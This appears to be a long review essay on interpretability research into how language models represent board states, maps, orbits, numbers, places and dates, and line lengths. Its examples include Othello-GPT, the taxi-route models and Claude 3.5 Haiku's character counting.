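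Under a definition like this, a network can have a board model even if it fills in the board with hundreds of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for neurons that follow particular rules, but still describes a network that first updates its board and then uses the board to find legal moves. The late-game shortcuts are harder to fit into the definition, because the board only partly determines the output there.

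Local rules are stronger evidence against the claim that the network has learned the rules of Othello in general form. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats Othello-GPT as having learned a hidden model of both the board and the rules, but the edits support a model of the board much better than a model of the rules. A commenter on the 2024 post suggested that a collection of local rules may be close to the best method available to a network with this design, so it is not necessarily a sign of poor learning. A transformer that cannot update the board move by move does have to do much of the work in parallel.

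### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a street map as the hidden state. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence listed the origin, the destination and the compass direction of every step. They trained separate transformers on shortest routes, shortest routes under varying traffic, and random routes.

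The models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their top-ranked next steps were legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection at least 91% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of intersections.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has fully recovered the map if the next steps it allows are exactly right after every possible sequence, but being nearly right guarantees much less. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that keeps no record of the board and always gives every column a probability of one seventh is right about the legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

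Their own test uses longer sequences of moves. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, for any two distinct states of a system like this, at least one sequence of future moves is legal from one state but not from the other. A model that has recovered the map should therefore allow the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. After two routes that lead to different states, the continuations it allows should differ in the way the map requires. The researchers counted a continuation as allowed if the model gave every step in it a probability above 1%.

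They applied the same test to the two original Othello-GPT networks. In the table, precision measures what share of the distinctions the model makes between two states are correct, and recall measures what share of the true distinctions it makes. A perfect model would score 1 throughout.

| Training data | Same state treated alike | Different states: precision | Different states: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
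| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes, varying traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random routes | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random Othello | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The models trained on shortest routes scored low partly because of what they had to predict. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would also have low recall, because it would give almost no probability to a legal step that leads away from the destination. This doesn't explain the result for the model trained on random routes, which still failed half the time to treat two routes to the same state alike. However, the test is strict, because the researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes and counted a single disagreement as a failure.

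Vafa and colleagues generated 6,400 routes with the random-route model and tried to reconstruct the model's implied map from them. They used real streets wherever possible and added a false one only when a route made no sense without it. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the false streets in the model's map.

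The incoherence made it harder for the shortest-route model to handle detours. The researchers simulated detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen step with the legal step it had ranked lowest. With 1% of steps replaced, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 6%. The share fell much less for the random-route model.

Othello-GPT followed the same pattern. When 10% of moves were replaced by random legal ones, the copy trained on random games still completed 97% of games legally, while the copy trained on championship games completed only 5%. Players trying to win reach fewer kinds of position, which may be why the championship copy learned less about the board. But it was also trained on less than a hundredth as many games, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

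### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa, Chang and colleagues, applies a different kind of test to a model of planetary motion. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, turned the positions of the planets into tokens and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next one. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then asked whether it had found anything like Newton's law of gravitation:

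$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The force $F$ between a planet and its sun depends on their masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the distance $r$ between them, and $G$ is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the model to output this force, using the correct values at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits. Its predictions elsewhere were poor. They repeated the test with thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched the model's outputs. Each of five samples produced a different formula, and none was Newton's. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. When they gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the correct law every time.

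A model can predict these orbits without calculating any force. The simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another, so each planet follows an ellipse, and Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits this way before Newton explained them. A planet's own mass also has almost no effect on its path, so its positions reveal very little about the force on it. In the larger test, Vafa and colleagues gave the model two correct force values from each test orbit, so that only the distance varied. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses. The model still did not produce the correct law. This shows that it did not use Newton's law to generalise, but not that it lacked anything it needed for prediction.

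The force experiment is one case of a more general method, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill in unseen cases in one way rather than another after a few examples. In the Othello version, the researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the model on 100 move sequences with the labels of the boards they led to. They did this with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the same pretrained model each time. If the model generalises by board, it should give the same label to two sequences that lead to the same board, and should not consistently do so for sequences that lead to different boards. Two quantities measure this:

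$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\left(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\right)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\left(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\right)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the board after the moves $x$, and $\hat m_D$ is the model after fine-tuning on the labels $D$. The researchers rescaled R-IB and D-IB so that 0 is an uninformative model and 1 is a perfect one. A transformer pretrained on 20 million Othello games scored 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB. One with no Othello pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84, so pretraining did not help by these measures. The pretrained model was especially likely to give the same label to different boards that had the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that it groups boards by their legal next moves.

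These results are compatible with the probes that read the board almost perfectly, because a network can represent the board accurately and still generalise from a few arbitrary labels by using something else in its activations, such as the order of the moves. The same study also found that pretraining left the model with useful information about the board. After fine-tuning to predict which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. The inductive bias test is therefore better evidence of how a model will adapt to new tasks than of whether it represents the board.

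*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examined the unresolved question of why the orbit model failed to find the force. The network's design may be part of the reason. Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier network that did recover the law of gravitation from orbital data, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

### From artificial data to ordinary text

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that next-token training can only produce surface statistics, but it doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary text keeps a similar record of what the text describes. Othello-GPT uses all of its roughly 25 million parameters for one game on a 64-square board, and the moves fully determine the position. Ordinary text leaves out most of the situation it describes, contains mistakes and covers countless subjects, which have to share the network's limited capacity. People also write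 with a purpose, and models trained on purposeful moves and routes represented their worlds less coherently than models trained on random ones.

Similar tests of general language models have been small. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave several models puzzles about which of three people sits in which seat. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when the researchers gave it two different sets of clues that allowed the same seating arrangements, and asked whether further clues were possible, its answers matched in only 21% of cases. For the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten values were forces. The models' estimates of the missing values were mostly poor.

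Newer models have replaced all of these, and neither experiment examined activations. A wrong answer could also mean that the model misread the task, not that it lacked the information. Researchers can run stronger tests when a text determines a quantity exactly, such as the value of a number or the length of a line, because they can then look for that quantity inside an ordinary language model and edit it.

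## How models represent numbers

A written number has an exact value, so researchers can look for that value in a model's activations. The Llama 3 models have a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, while Mistral 7B uses one token per digit. Token IDs don't encode these values, so a model that treats 17 as odd or as close to 18 must have learned to do so from its training text.

Studies have found evidence that language models represent numbers in four ways: along a straight line, on a scale that compresses large values, as separate digits, and on circles. The findings differ partly because the studies' methods detect different things.

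### A line and a compressed scale

In the simplest encoding, numbers are evenly spaced along one direction in the model's activations. Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes to read numbers this way. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) notes that the probes' estimates correlated well with the true values but were rarely exact. An approximate magnitude can't explain how models often get exact answers.

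AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, tested for a different scale, which psychologists have proposed for human number sense. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios take up equal distances, so the gap from 10 to 20 is as long as the gap from 100 to 200. The researchers gave six models prompts that repeated various numbers, and recorded the activations just before the model repeated the last one. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most without using the numbers' values. If $p_i$ is the average position of numbers near $10^i$, the spacing follows

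$$p_{i+1} - p_i \approx \alpha \beta^i$$

An evenly spaced line would give $\beta = 10$, and a logarithmic scale would give $\beta = 1$. The six models had values between 0.54 and 1.33, although in one, Llama-3.1-8B, the positions followed numerical order only loosely. When AlQuabeh and colleagues used a method that looks for the direction best matching the true values, $\beta$ rose to between 1.15 and 14.87. Different methods can therefore find different number scales in the same activations.

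Large numbers often have more tokens, so the apparent scale might reflect length instead of value. As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment with random letter strings of matching lengths. The main direction explained less of the variation for letters than for numbers in all six models. But in Pythia-2.8B the letters were almost as well ordered as the numbers and had nearly the same $\beta$ (0.53 and 0.54, respectively), so length may account for much of the scale in that model.

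In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) measured the distances between the activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the second half of the layers of a Llama and a Mistral model, these distances matched differences between the numbers' logarithms better than differences between the numbers themselves. Cacioli argues that this is compatible with the success of linear probes, because a short stretch of a logarithmic scale is nearly straight. For example, the step from 100 to 101 on that scale is only about 10% longer than the step from 110 to 111.

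The compression may come from how often different numbers appear in text. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers in web pages and found that the frequency of a number $n$ falls roughly as $n^{-0.77}$, so a number ten times as large appears about a sixth as often. According to the theory of efficient coding, a system with limited capacity should use more of it to distinguish common values, and for a distribution like this one the best scale is approximately logarithmic.

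Cacioli also found that a model can have such a scale without using it well. Both models arranged durations and distances on compressed scales, yet they were no better than chance at judging which of two durations or distances was longer. In early layers, shifting the activations along the magnitude direction affected number comparisons 4.1 times as much as shifting them in random directions. In later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, it affected them only 1.2 times as much.

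### Separate digits

Levy and Geva started from the mistakes models make in addition. The correct answer to 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one. If the model stored each number as a slightly inaccurate magnitude, near misses such as 834 should be the most common errors.

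The researchers trained a separate probe for each base-10 digit, which mapped the activations to one of ten positions on a circle, where 9 is next to 0. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. On average across all but the earliest layers, the probes recovered every digit of 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for most other bases recovered every digit of no more than about 20% of the numbers.

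A probe that placed the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1% of the time, though this was a much harder test than distinguishing ten positions. The probe couldn't recover the exact value, but the activations may still contain an approximate magnitude. Levy and Geva suggest that storing digits separately is more robust to small errors. A 1% error turns 120 into 121 if the network stores the number as a magnitude, but is too small to change any digit if the network stores each one separately.

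Levy and Geva also moved the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle while Llama 3 8B processed a prompt such as "375 + 0 =", which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A similar edit based on a linear encoding succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the output, but the edits failed so often that the model may well have other encodings too, as Levy and Geva acknowledge. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of a sum, which adds some support for digit-wise encoding.

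### Circles and the helix

Numbers can also lie on circles that do not correspond to single digits. On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ is at the angle

$$\theta = \frac{2\pi n}{T}$$

and has the coordinates $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Every $T$ steps complete a full turn, so numbers with the same remainder after division by $T$ share a point. This kind of representation is called a Fourier feature. The number 17 has the following positions on circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100:

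| Period | Position of 17 | Angle, without full turns | Other numbers at the same point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | All other odd numbers |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | 2, 7, 12, 22 and so on |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | 7, 27, 37 and so on |
| 100 | 17 | 61.2° | 117, 217 and so on |

The largest circle is enough to identify any number below 100, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could turn 17 into 18. On the circle of period 10, neighbours are 36° apart. A network can get the approximate value from the largest circle and the exact last digit from the circle of period 10, much as a person reads the hour and minute hands of a clock.

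The circle of period 2 places odd and even numbers at opposite points, so a linear operation can tell them apart. The circle of period 10 also contains this information, since the last digit determines whether a number is odd, but odd and even numbers alternate around it, so no straight cut can separate them.

The circle of period 10 carries the same information as Levy and Geva's circle for the units digit. But a circle of period 100 does not carry the same information as a circle for the tens digit, because it places 17 and 18 at different points, while the tens-digit circle places them at the same point.

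Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined circles with a line. They ran the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a pattern repeats at each period. The activations after the first layer had strong components at periods 2, 5 and 10. The researchers added a period of 100, partly because its component was large and partly because people write numbers in base 10. For numbers from 0 to 99, the main direction of variation was also roughly a straight line. They therefore modelled the activations $h_a$ for a number $a$ as

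$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]^{\top}$$

The matrix $C$, fitted to the data, places the line and the four circles within the residual stream. If there were only one circle, increasing $a$ would move the point around the circle and along the line together, tracing a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the version with four circles and one shared line a generalised helix.

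To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers gave it addition problems and replaced the activations for the first number with those the helix formula predicts for a different number. They then measured how much the model's score for the new correct answer rose. At the most effective layer, the helix raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the new number's real activations. Circles without the line raised it by 6.83, and a smooth curve without circles raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit just any arrangement of the numbers.

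On three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, replacing GPT-J's activations with a nine-dimensional PCA approximation worked better than replacing them with the helix, which also has nine dimensions. GPT-J must therefore have information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

### Whether the encodings are compatible

The residual stream of Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions, enough for a magnitude scale and several circles in different directions. The four encodings can therefore coexist, and the helix includes a line and circles. Disagreements arise mainly when researchers claim that one encoding is the only one or the most important.

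The choice of numbers also affects what a study can find. Every number above 10 that Cacioli used, except 15, ends in zero, so these numbers share a point on the circle of period 10. He had planned to look for periodic structure only if the smooth scales fitted poorly, and they fitted well. His results therefore support a compressed scale but provide little evidence for or against circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark's roughly straight line covers only numbers below 100, where mild compression would be hard to see.

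When Kantamneni and Tegmark included three-digit numbers, GPT-J's representations jumped sharply at 100 along their main direction of variation, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones. Neither a straight line nor a smooth logarithmic curve would have such a jump.

### Places and dates

Models also represent quantities that the text does not state. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models the names of tens of thousands of places, historical figures, artworks and news headlines. They trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from the activations at the end of each name. On new names, the probes for the largest model reached an $R^2$ of 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died and 0.36 for places in New York City.

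Such a probe might succeed even if the model had no map. If the model represented only which country each place is in, the probe could learn where each country is and put every place at its country's centre. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left out one whole country at a time when training the probe. For each place tested, they measured the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out countries raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe usually put places from the missing country in the right direction relative to others, but at the wrong coordinates. The researchers consider this weak evidence that the model has learned geographical positions. When they left out whole centuries, the error for historical figures hardly changed.

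Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons whose activity varied with location or date. In Llama-2-7B, changing the activity of one of the date neurons changed the decade the model predicted for the release of a song, film or book. This is evidence that the model uses information about dates, but the experiment tested only one neuron and a narrow kind of prompt.

### Control tasks for probes

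The country centres example illustrates a general objection to probes. A probe is itself trained, so it may learn the answers instead of reading them from the network. If the activations preserve each word's identity, a large enough probe could memorise an arbitrary label for each word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their main example was a probe that identifies parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an earlier language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The activations could not contain these labels, so a probe could only memorise them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

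A linear probe identified 97.2% of the parts of speech and 71.2% of the random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 percentage points. A small neural network identified 97.3% of the parts of speech but also 92.8% of the random labels. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its success was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

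Some researchers dispute the design of the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task always gives a word the same label, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The control may be an easy memory exercise that does not resemble language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be described given the activations. Control tasks are still used, for example in *Refit the Probe* (2026), where probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance on a task about odd and even counts, while those trained on the real labels were almost always right.

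Memorisation is less of a concern for Levy and Geva's digit probes, because they were tested on numbers that were not in the probes' training data. Memorising the label of 316 would not help a probe label 317 unless the activations relate the two. Memorisation is a greater concern for Cacioli's magnitude probe, which had 4,096 inputs and only 26 numbers to fit. It therefore fitted perfectly at every layer, and he had to rely on other checks.

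A control task can show that the information comes from the activations, but not how it got there. For numbers, some of the structure is present before any network processes the text.

### Periodic patterns without calculation

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, studied where the periodic structure comes from. They examined token embeddings, the vectors that replace token IDs at the start of a network, for the numbers from 0 to 999. If $e(n)$ is the embedding of $n$, the Fourier transform gives the strength of a pattern with period $T$, apart from a constant factor, as

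$$S_T = \left\lVert \sum_{n=0}^{999} e(n)\, e^{-2\pi i n/T} \right\rVert$$

A spike in $S_T$ at period $T$ means that the embeddings contain a pattern that repeats every $T$ numbers. The researchers found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and in language models with other designs, such as Mamba, xLSTM and Kimi-Linear. They found the same spikes in GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word a fixed vector based on the text around it.

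The same spikes appeared without a model, when the researchers replaced each number's embedding with how often that number appears in the training text. People write round numbers especially often, which is enough to create a pattern that repeats every ten numbers.

A spike does not guarantee that a linear probe can read a number's remainder. Fu and colleagues prove this with embeddings that consist of a single value:

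$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B \left\lfloor \frac{n}{T} \right\rfloor$$

If $T = 10$, $A = 5$ and $B = 0.03$, the number 17 is at 35.03, 27 is at 35.06 and 18 is at 40.03. All numbers ending in 7 lie close together, and a linear classifier can separate the ten groups perfectly. If $B$ is 50 instead, 17 is at 85, 18 is at 90 and 27 is at 135. The numbers are in their ordinary order, so the last digits run from 0 to 9 repeatedly. A linear classifier can divide this line into at most ten intervals, so it can identify the last digit of no more than 10.9% of the thousand numbers.

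The spike is equally strong in both cases because its strength, including its harmonics, depends only on how far apart the averages of the ten groups are, and changing $B$ does not affect those distances. Whether a probe can separate the groups also depends on how widely the numbers within each group are spread.

Trained networks can also have a spike at period 10 when a probe can't recover a number's remainder after division by 10. Fu and colleagues trained models of up to about 320 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, then scored probes for this remainder on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The probes scored 85 on the transformer and 78 on Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, had a stronger spike than the transformer, but its probe scored near zero. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its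 input as in a transformer, raised the LSTM's score to 39.

The researchers also changed the training conditions to find out which signals make the remainders readable. The spikes survived every change, but the transformer's score for division by 10 did not:

| Change to training | Probe score |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight number tokens can interact | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
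| No number can interact with another | 45.0 |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by sequences of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number redrawn at random according to overall frequency | About 0 |

The readable structure thus comes from several sources. The words around a number matter, since moving numbers into unrelated documents lowered the score sharply. Other numbers nearby and a longer context also help. The way people write numbers matters too, as the probes read remainders well for division by 2, 5 and 10 but stayed near chance for 3, 7 and 9.

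Training on arithmetic can also produce embeddings from which a number's remainders can be read. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits. Each token of the answer was therefore a sum that starts again from zero after 999, and remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 could be read almost perfectly from the embeddings. When every number and answer fitted into one token, no sum wrapped around, and accuracy at reading the remainders stayed near chance.

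The distribution of numbers in text is therefore enough to produce some number structure. Even a table of frequencies has periodic spikes, although it cannot add or compare numbers. Readable remainders are better evidence that training has organised the numbers usefully. When Fu and colleagues fine-tuned their transformers on addition, the one trained on unaltered text learned much faster than the one trained on randomly redrawn numbers. But word2vec, another method that gives each word a fixed vector, still scored 29 for remainders on division by 10.

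A token's embedding is the same in every text, so it can store the fact that 17 is odd without the network calculating anything. To show that a network calculates, researchers need to show that it represents and uses a quantity that no single token supplies, such as the sum of two numbers or the length of the current line.

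## How a model counts characters to place line breaks

Source code, email archives and court rulings often have a fixed line width, so a model trained on such text has to predict where each line ends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, from token lengths to the final prediction.

The main example is a short passage wrapped at 50 characters. Its third line begins "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word should be "aluminum", but with the space before it the line would reach 51 characters, so a line break has to come first. Haiku gave the line break a probability of 0.79. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits because the line reaches only 46 characters.

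The passage does not state the limit of 50, so the model has to infer it from the earlier lines. The limit must be at least 49, because the first line has 49 characters, and at most 52, because adding "the" from the start of the second line would have taken the first line to 53. Even an ideal reader could not entirely rule out that "aluminum" fits. Gurnee and colleagues did not examine how closely the model's estimate of the limit follows this reasoning.

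For broader tests, the researchers removed the line breaks from a varied collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. By the third line of a passage, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

The researchers first searched for the mechanism using only probes and interventions, and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. An attribution graph of the "aluminum" passage then showed them the right ones. The model estimates the length of the current line and the width of earlier lines, and combines them to estimate how many characters are left on the line. It then compares this number with the length of the predicted next word.

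### Adding up token lengths

The count starts with the token embeddings, which through training come to reflect each token's length in characters. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for token lengths from 1 to 14, and the probes' directions formed a rough circle with an added ripple.

Attention heads then have to combine the lengths of all the tokens in the line. A head computes a weighted average, which does not grow as the line gets longer. In the archival version of the study, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) describe a simplified head that gets around this by using the last line break. The head puts a small weight $\alpha$ on each token since the break and all its remaining weight on the break itself, which contributes nothing to the output. If the tokens have $c_1, \ldots, c_j$ characters, and each contributes a vector $v$ multiplied by its length, the output is

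$$\alpha\,(c_1 + c_2 + \cdots + c_j)\,v$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, tokens of 3, 5 and 8 characters give an output of $0.8v$, and another token of 4 characters raises it to $1.0v$. This head can count 20 tokens before it has no weight left for the line break.

The heads in Haiku are less exact. One of them attends only to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line. During those tokens, its output favours counts between 5 and 20 characters and suppresses counts between 30 and 80. After that, its output favours a count of about 40, which is roughly right for eight tokens of five characters each. The head then corrects for token length. If the tokens it attends to have fewer than four characters, the output shifts towards counts of 10 to 35, and if they have five or more, it shifts the other way. Other heads do much the same but stop attending to the break at different points in the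 line.

Haiku starts its count by multiplying the number of tokens by their average length, with a correction for long and short tokens. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97, partly because the second-layer heads can refine the first layer's estimate.

This account leaves out the MLPs. Gurnee and colleagues set them aside because the attention heads affected the count about four times as much.

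### A curve in six dimensions

A linear probe on the residual stream after the second layer predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. Even with this fit, the probe is typically off by about 5 characters if the counts have a standard deviation of 40. Probes trained to choose among the 150 possible counts also had a typical error of 5 characters.

The linear probe succeeds even though the counts lie along a curve in the activations rather than a straight line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. Six directions captured 95% of the variance. Within these six dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three. Mathematicians call a curve or surface of this kind a manifold.

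The researchers first noticed the count as a set of ten features, each active over part of the line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts, two neighbouring features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. The ten features and the curve describe the same structure, since the features alone reproduce the curve closely. Feature dictionaries of other sizes contained features with very similar ranges, so the division into ten is probably not an artifact of one dictionary.

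The ranges get wider later in the line, so the model represents high counts less precisely than low ones. Other researchers found similarly compressed scales for written numbers. Gurnee and colleagues also compare the features to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location, though they describe the parallel as suggestive rather than exact.

One dimension would not be enough to represent this count. The 150 values would lie along a ray, and neighbouring values would have to be far enough apart to stay distinguishable despite noise. The vector for 150 would then be many times as long as the vector for 1. Transformers handle such large differences in length badly, partly because they rescale the residual stream before each attention layer and MLP.

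Using 150 dimensions, one for each count, would keep the values apart but leave less room in the residual stream for other information. It would also make 42 no more similar to 43 than to 120, so later layers could not treat a small counting error as less serious than a large one. A curve in six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts close together and distant ones well separated, and the vectors can all have similar lengths.

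Because of this compromise, the similarity between the vectors for two counts falls below zero as the counts get further apart, then rises above it again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern in an artificial example by arranging 150 points in a ring, each similar only to its neighbours, and calculating the best approximation in five dimensions. The calculation amounts to keeping the strongest waves of a Fourier transform, which links the curve to the circles that researchers have found for written numbers. For Haiku's curve, Fourier waves explained at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of PCA directions.

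The researchers call such rippled curves optimal. This is true for the pattern of similarity they assumed in the example, but it does not prove that training produced Haiku's curve because it was optimal.

### Finding the end of the line

To tell how close a line is to its end, the model has to compare the current count with the line width. A second set of features, active on line-break tokens, represents the width as the number of characters since the previous break.

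Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads make the comparison. The current token's query carries the count $i$, and the key from an earlier line break carries the width $k$. The head attends strongly to the break when the two vectors match.

This comparison is another reason why one dimension is not enough. If the count and the width were each stored as a multiple of a single vector, the head could only multiply them. For a given width, the match would keep increasing with the count, with nothing to mark the point where the line is nearly full. With two dimensions, the head can rotate one set of vectors relative to the other. If both quantities lay on a circle with period $T$, the strength of the match would be

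$$\cos\frac{2\pi\,(k - i - \varepsilon)}{T}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the amount of rotation, measured in characters. The match is strongest when the line is $\varepsilon$ characters short of the width. Haiku's curve has more dimensions than a circle, but the head rotates it in a similar way.

Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect of this rotation with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the residual stream, the directions for a count and a width were most similar when the two numbers were equal, but the similarity was still only about 0.25. After the boundary head transformed them, the similarity peaked close to 1, where the count was slightly less than the width. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

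Because the match depends on the difference between the two numbers, the same head works for any line width. It also works with other separators, such as double line breaks and the vertical bars in tables.

The output of a single boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters remain. The first head examined gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Its output changes most between 0 and 10 characters and between 15 and 20. The output of a second head in the same layer changes most between 10 and 20 characters, and that of a third between 5 and 15. Each head's output varies along roughly a straight line, but the sum of their outputs follows a curve in two dimensions, with the possible values evenly spaced along it. These two dimensions contain 92% of the variance in the model's representation of characters remaining. Two dimensions may be enough because the number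 of characters remaining has a smaller range than the character count.

### Whether the next word fits

Predicting a line break requires the length of the next word as well as the space remaining. With an estimated ten characters left, "tin" would fit but a longer word might not. In the attribution graph for the "aluminum" passage, the most influential feature is in a late layer and is active when the expected next word is too long for the line. Its two strongest inputs are a feature for the approaching end of the line and one that promotes "aluminum". The late-layer feature makes the line break more probable and "aluminum" less so. Other features have the opposite effect when the next word only just fits.

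About 90% of the way through the network, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next token vary along directions that are nearly at right angles. The two quantities therefore act like the axes of a graph, and a flat boundary can separate the cases where the next word fits from those where it does not. If they shared one direction, ten characters remaining and a word of five might produce the same total as five characters remaining and a word of ten, even though only the first word fits.

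Gurnee and colleagues found such a boundary from averaged activations. When they tested it on real text, it had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that 91% of the time it gave a higher score to a random position where a line break was due than to one where it was not, compared with 50% by chance. Some errors occur because Haiku expects a different next word from the one in the text, and others because the test used only three dimensions.

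Haiku doesn't seem to use the ideal method, which would be to take the probability of every word that is too long for the line and give all of it to the line break. When the researchers removed the line breaks from a passage, Haiku's next-token probabilities changed in ways this method would not explain. The researchers did not work out how Haiku handles words made of several tokens, or how it combines the widths of several earlier lines into one estimate.

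### Testing whether the model uses the count

The evidence so far comes mostly from reading activations and weights. To test whether the count affects the output, the researchers removed the dimensions containing it from one early layer and measured the change in loss, using the removal of the same number of random dimensions as a control. Removing the count raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. Removing the two dimensions for characters remaining had the same effect.

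They also replaced the count with a different one. At the end of the "aluminum" passage, where the true count is 42, they changed the activations $a$ to

$$a' = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation for a count of $c$. They made this change in three early layers and on the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to alter whether the model predicted a line break. Substituting a different number of characters remaining also changed the prediction. These experiments are much stronger evidence than the probe's $R^2$ of 0.985.

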